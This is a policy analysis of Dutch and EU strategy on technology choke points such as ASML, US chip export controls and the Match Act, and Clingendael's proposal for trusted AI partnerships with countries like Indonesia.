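The 2024 report advises Europe to "identify and own choke points" as quantum supply chains develop. In the Clingendael Institute's *Beyond LEGO* (2025), Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and Jelle van den Wijngaard extended the idea to all digital technology. They use the example of an AI chatbot to show how many layers a digital product needs, from raw materials and chips to data and software. Europe can't lead in all of them, so they want it to concentrate money where it already competes and can control a step that others need. They call the result strategic indispensability, and argue that other countries have less reason to coerce Europe if they depend on it as much as it depends on them.

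Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* similarly advises the EU to build on its strengths in semiconductors instead of copying whole chip industries. The usual example is ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced AI chips. ASML competes with the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Clingendael Institute's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) argues that the pace of progress in AI hardware effectively depends on this one Dutch company.

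The evidence in Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a paper based on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials, suggests that this choke point gives very little leverage over Washington, even though it should give more than any other in Europe. The Dutch seemed to gain something at first. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers, which an American official described as a "down payment" towards allied support. ASML also went on shipping DUV machines to China for months after the Dutch controls took effect, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

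But the former officials told Dylan that the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines, and the Dutch recovered control of the licences in September 2024 only by adopting matching rules. The former American officials said they had held back mostly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

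ASML depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and American law allows Washington to control foreign products that use American technology. The Dutch government could hurt American companies badly by withholding the machines, but doing so would put ASML's business at risk. Dylan concludes that a choke point gives a smaller country leverage only if the larger power cannot easily replace what is withheld, would lose more from a cut-off than the smaller country would, and could not force the smaller country to give in by escalating elsewhere. ASML meets the first condition and probably fails the other two.

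This weakens the promise of *Beyond LEGO*, but indispensability still has value. ASML brings the Netherlands a great deal of income, and China still needs its machines. The Clingendael Institute's *Fragmented Europe* (2026) is more cautious, saying that this position gives the Dutch leverage but also exposes them to US-China rivalry. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors recognised part of the problem in 2024, when they wrote that European countries could resist Washington better if they depended on it less for defence. New choke points in quantum technology would not change that dependence.

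### Joining Washington's coalition and resisting its bill

The authors had hoped that the Trade and Technology Council would help make the EU a more equal partner. In 2022, the council helped the EU and the United States coordinate sanctions on Russia within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. It does not appear to have played a similar role in the disputes of 2026, which the Dutch government took up with Washington directly.

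The United States meanwhile built its own coalition, Pax Silica, in which allied countries coordinate supply chains for AI, from raw materials to finished chips. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the countries at its launch, and the Netherlands was the only EU member to take part, according to the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed its declaration in Washington in June 2026. The Dutch government said in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) that membership would strengthen economic security and bring investment and jobs. The EU, Germany and Greece also joined, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association.

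On the same trip, Sjoerdsma lobbied against the Match Act, a bill that members of both American parties had introduced in April. Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* that he objected to "cooperation by force". The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to impose American controls directly, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China, so the dispute is about DUV machines and the maintenance of those already in China.

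ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML's finance chief argues that further limits would only push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that cutting off Chinese memory-chip makers could also hurt American buyers by raising prices for servers and consumer devices when supplies are already tight.

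Joining Pax Silica did not protect the Netherlands from the bill. In November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU, Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He was also working with Germany and France. If the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

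This is close to the 2024 scenario in which European countries coordinate while the United States acts alone. It also resembles a coalition of technology holders, since German companies make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's EUV machines. Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues had recommended writing European controls in advance, but this coalition formed to resist a foreign bill. On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before Congress, and its supporters hoped to pass it with the annual defence bill before the end of the year.

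## What the Netherlands and the EU could offer other countries in AI

The American government can restrict AI models as well as chipmaking machines. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The government has since lifted the restriction.

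Okano-Heijmans had warned of such dependence in November 2025. She co-wrote *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the country's digital infrastructure authority. The report uses expert interviews and a workshop to develop three scenarios for the next three to five years. In one, freely available AI helps terrorists and criminals. In another, AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, upset labour markets and the balance of power. In the third, Europe relies entirely on American or Chinese AI, which the authors estimate would have a high impact on all six Dutch national security interests. The report recommends licences for risky autonomous machines, independent checks on software updates, human oversight in fields such as healthcare, and steady investment in European technology.

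Heijmans and Gomes make the last point more strongly in a 2026 op-ed whose Dutch title means "To keep the Netherlands safe, we must lead in AI". On 16 June the business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad published an article on the Anthropic affair that Clingendael lists among her media appearances. The headline quotes advice to make sure you can always switch to another AI model, but does not attribute it to her.

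### The case for trusted AI partnerships

Countries can switch AI suppliers only if there are good alternatives, and most countries build no leading models of their own. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a policy brief for the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes that Europe provide some of these alternatives through "trusted AI partnerships". In each partnership, the EU or a member state would offer another country a package of AI tools, skills, rules and investment.

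Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues argue that AI models reflect the values of the countries that make them. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", which include the ideology of the Communist Party. In the United States, an executive order issued with the AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to keep the federal government from using "woke" AI, such as models whose output promotes diversity and inclusion. They also point to American health aid that comes with long-term agreements to share data. They conclude that countries should be able to create, adapt or govern the AI they use, which is hard to do with closed models from two superpowers.

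The proposal builds on Global Gateway, the EU's programme for infrastructure and digital investment in partner countries. In *Dutch niches for Global Gateway in the digital domain*, the first of five Clingendael briefs on the programme's digital side, Ferreira Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2023) argued that the Netherlands could complement the programme's large infrastructure projects. They saw Dutch strengths in farming technology, financial technology, cybersecurity and data centres, and expected Dutch companies to gain new markets in return.

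Little had changed by the fifth brief, *Connecting the Dots*, in which Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2025) found that only six of Global Gateway's 46 flagship projects for 2025 were digital. All six were hard infrastructure, such as internet connections in Somalia and a chip factory in Malaysia. Few member states can lead projects of that size, so Gomes and Okano-Heijmans want them to contribute applications for fields such as farming and healthcare, which can show results sooner.

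The EU's International Digital Strategy of June 2025 includes a "tech business offer", which connects partner countries with European technology companies. An offer can cover several layers of technology, from data centres to the applications that run on them. Heijmans and colleagues adapt this layered format to AI, with six components that partners can combine according to their needs.

| Component | What Europe would provide | Dutch contribution |
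|---|---|---|
| Talent exchange and capacity building | Training, joint research and visa routes for students, engineers and entrepreneurs | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam, and Clingendael's diplomatic academy |
| Governance, regulation and auditing | Advice on AI rules and on checking how algorithms affect human rights | The Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use |
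| Sectoral AI applications | Tools adapted to local needs | Agritech, cybersecurity, and health and education technology |
| AI infrastructure | Help in securing computing power, data centres, chips and energy | Data centres, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | Investment in raw materials, partly to diversify Europe's own supplies | Finance and technology |
| Human-centred approach | Transparent systems that don't tie customers to one supplier, including open-source and European models | The government's policy of making software open unless there is a reason not to |

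The mix of software and raw materials could cause friction. Raw materials are on the list largely because Europe needs them, and a country rich in minerals may suspect that the software is offered to make a mining deal more attractive. Heijmans and colleagues reply that partners would get help modernising their extraction industries, and cite the EU's partnerships with the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia, which link European demand for raw materials to African plans for industry. They also concede that the Dutch government has been slow to carry out its own policy on open software. Their institute, Clingendael, stands to gain some work from the plan because the table includes its academy.

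Okano-Heijmans and colleagues want Europe to develop technology jointly with advanced partners such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, ideally in parts of the supply chain where Europe could become indispensable. Europe would also agree with these partners on a common approach to AI governance. It would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant closed models and help them learn to regulate and audit AI.

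Member states would also specialise. The Netherlands could work with Denmark on AI governance, Germany on robotics and Estonia on digital public services. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues fear that if every government promotes its own companies in every field, the combined offer will not be good enough to compete with the United States and China. They are probably right, but they do not explain who would decide which companies governments must stop promoting in order to specialise.

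### Indonesia in six steps

The March brief sets out six steps for building a partnership. Clingendael's earlier work on Global Gateway shows what most of these steps would involve for Indonesia, although it covers digital technology in general rather than AI specifically.

1. **Identify your own strengths.** By 2025 Gomes and Okano-Heijmans had added health technology, education technology, semiconductors and logistics to the four Dutch strengths from the first brief. The Netherlands had 475 education technology companies, and 72 per cent of companies in an industry report said they used AI in their products.
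2. **Choose a partner.** Indonesia was already a preferred partner in Dutch trade and development policy.
3. **Find out what it needs.** Indonesia needs better cybersecurity for its fast-growing digital economy, more digital skills, more sustainable farming and better healthcare in remote areas. It also wants a chip industry, but European chip companies hesitate to invest because the country still lacks much of the necessary infrastructure and knowledge.
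4. **Compare rival offers.** Indonesia wants low prices. It regularly buys Chinese equipment for its mobile networks because it has no alternative at a competitive price, although it acknowledges the security risks.
5. **Match strengths with needs.** Gomes and Okano-Heijmans suggest starting with areas such as health and education technology, where Indonesian officials want to cooperate, and leaving aside the large infrastructure projects in which China is hard to beat on price.
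6. **Keep the offer up to date.** Europe would monitor the results and adjust. There is nothing to monitor in Indonesia yet, because *Connecting the Dots* stops at the match and describes no project.

A first project might be software that helps nurses on a remote island read medical scans. Indonesian officials would want to know what it cost, who would pay for it after the first few years and whether it worked with a poor internet connection. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans suggest where talks could start, but they name no product, supplier or price for Indonesia, so their work is not enough to judge whether Europe could win the contract.

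Dutch companies may need persuading too. The medical technology company Philips sits on Global Gateway's business advisory group, but by early 2025 it had not joined any announced project, and no other Dutch health technology company was taking part in the programme's 21 health projects. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans also report that officials in partner countries are largely unaware of what Global Gateway is, and that European embassy staff rarely seem to use the name.

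Demand looks more promising. In the five briefs, Clingendael found demand for agritech and cybersecurity in all six countries it studied: Indonesia, South Africa, India, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam. Demand for health and education technology was almost as widespread. But the briefs covered digital needs in general, and a ministry that wants better cybersecurity may not want AI for it, or may prefer an American supplier.

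China's position also varies from country to country. South Africa clearly prefers Chinese offers and sees virtually no limits to digital cooperation with Beijing. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans advise the EU to make concrete proposals that would help the South African government serve its population without depending on a single partner. They also suggest pointing to results in India and Brazil, which, like South Africa, belong to BRICS.

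India is trying to reduce its digital ties with China and banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020. That gives Europe an opportunity to work with India. But India also offers its own public digital systems to other countries, so Gomes and Okano-Heijmans recommend that Europe treat it more as an equal than as a recipient.

### Weak points in the plan

Okano-Heijmans and colleagues infer the bias of AI models from government rules rather than from the models' answers. The American order concerns the AI that federal agencies use, so a company could comply with it and still sell a different version in Nairobi. But developers may use one model everywhere to save money, in which case rules at home would also affect users abroad. Researchers could test whether they do by asking American, Chinese and European models the same political questions in Indonesian or Swahili.

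Dependence is a stronger argument for the plan than bias is, so the case for partnerships holds whatever the result. The June order, which came three months after the brief, cut off Anthropic's customers regardless of its models' values.

Openness is harder to defend as a European advantage, because the strongest open models in late 2026 are Chinese. Users can download an open model, run it on their own computers and adapt it, so a foreign government cannot simply switch it off. But a country that follows the advice to avoid closed American systems may well choose a Chinese model over one from Mistral, the French company that Okano-Heijmans and colleagues give as an example.

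Openness arguably still serves the partner country. Indonesia would have more control over a Chinese model on its own servers than over an American model it reaches through the internet. European companies could then sell testing, security and training for it. This might be good business, but it would do less to counter the spread of Chinese models, which is one of the brief's aims.

It would also require careful security checks. In November 2025, Gomes and colleagues warned about hidden vulnerabilities and biases in foreign models, and in their first scenario terrorists benefit from open AI. Heijmans and Gomes worked on both that publication and the March brief, yet the brief recommends open models without discussing their misuse.

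Europe is unlikely to match the best American models soon. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued after the order to Anthropic that Europe could not close the gap with Mythos quickly and that trying would be expensive. This supports the brief's emphasis on applications, where the Netherlands has more to offer.

But applications often run on someone else's model. If a Dutch farming tool in Kenya relied on an American model, an order from Washington could disable the tool there too, so its users would still depend on the United States despite having a European supplier. Heijmans and colleagues want to prevent customers from becoming tied to one vendor. A partnership could apply this to the Dutch product by requiring it to work with models from at least two countries. That would raise the cost, which matters to a buyer like Indonesia.

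Price is also the main reason to compare rival offers properly. The March brief lists this as one of six steps but leaves the comparison to Clingendael's earlier work. *Connecting the Dots* deals mainly with China, and its Indonesian example is network equipment. It doesn't compare the prices of AI services or examine American companies' offers. Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues call their brief exploratory, and any AI prices listed in March would have been out of date by the summer. Still, a government should have a current comparison before paying for a partnership.

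The division between advanced and developing partners is also unclear. India and Brazil appear both among the countries to which Europe would give adaptable tools and among the advanced partners with which it would develop technology. A country could reasonably belong in both groups, since India can be strong in public digital systems and still want help with farming. This is a reason to divide the work by sector instead of by country, so that Europe could learn from India in one field and sell to it in another.

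### From proposal to policy

AI diplomacy already had some support in The Hague. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues note that David van Weel, then foreign minister, called in November 2025 for AI to become a regular part of Dutch trade missions. The government's 2026 international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, has much in common with their proposal.

The government describes the Dutch AI sector as still fairly small and in need of customers abroad. It wants to use embassies and trade missions to open markets, especially in fields such as farming, logistics and health. It also thinks a European AI offer that protects human rights could be an important alternative for countries without their own AI capacity. To help build that capacity, it supports an international network on AI standards and shares the Algorithm Register as an example.

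The government is more cautious than Okano-Heijmans and colleagues about offering an alternative to the United States. It considers complete independence neither feasible nor desirable. It wants secure access to the most advanced models and hopes to stay close to the leading AI countries where it can. Its partnership plans focus on countries with key positions in the AI supply chain, which favours the advanced partners in the March brief over countries like Kenya.

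The strategy names no partner countries and sets no budget. Neither the strategy nor the March brief reports a trusted AI partnership that has been signed or funded. The Dutch trade minister did sign an AI agreement in 2026, Pax Silica, but it is an American initiative.

The cabinet will report to parliament on the strategy every two years, and it wants to use the Dutch presidency of the EU in 2029 to strengthen the EU's external policy on AI. But Global Gateway's first investment cycle ends in 2027. A pilot in one of the six countries, with a named supplier and a budget, would give the EU some evidence before it decides what to fund next.
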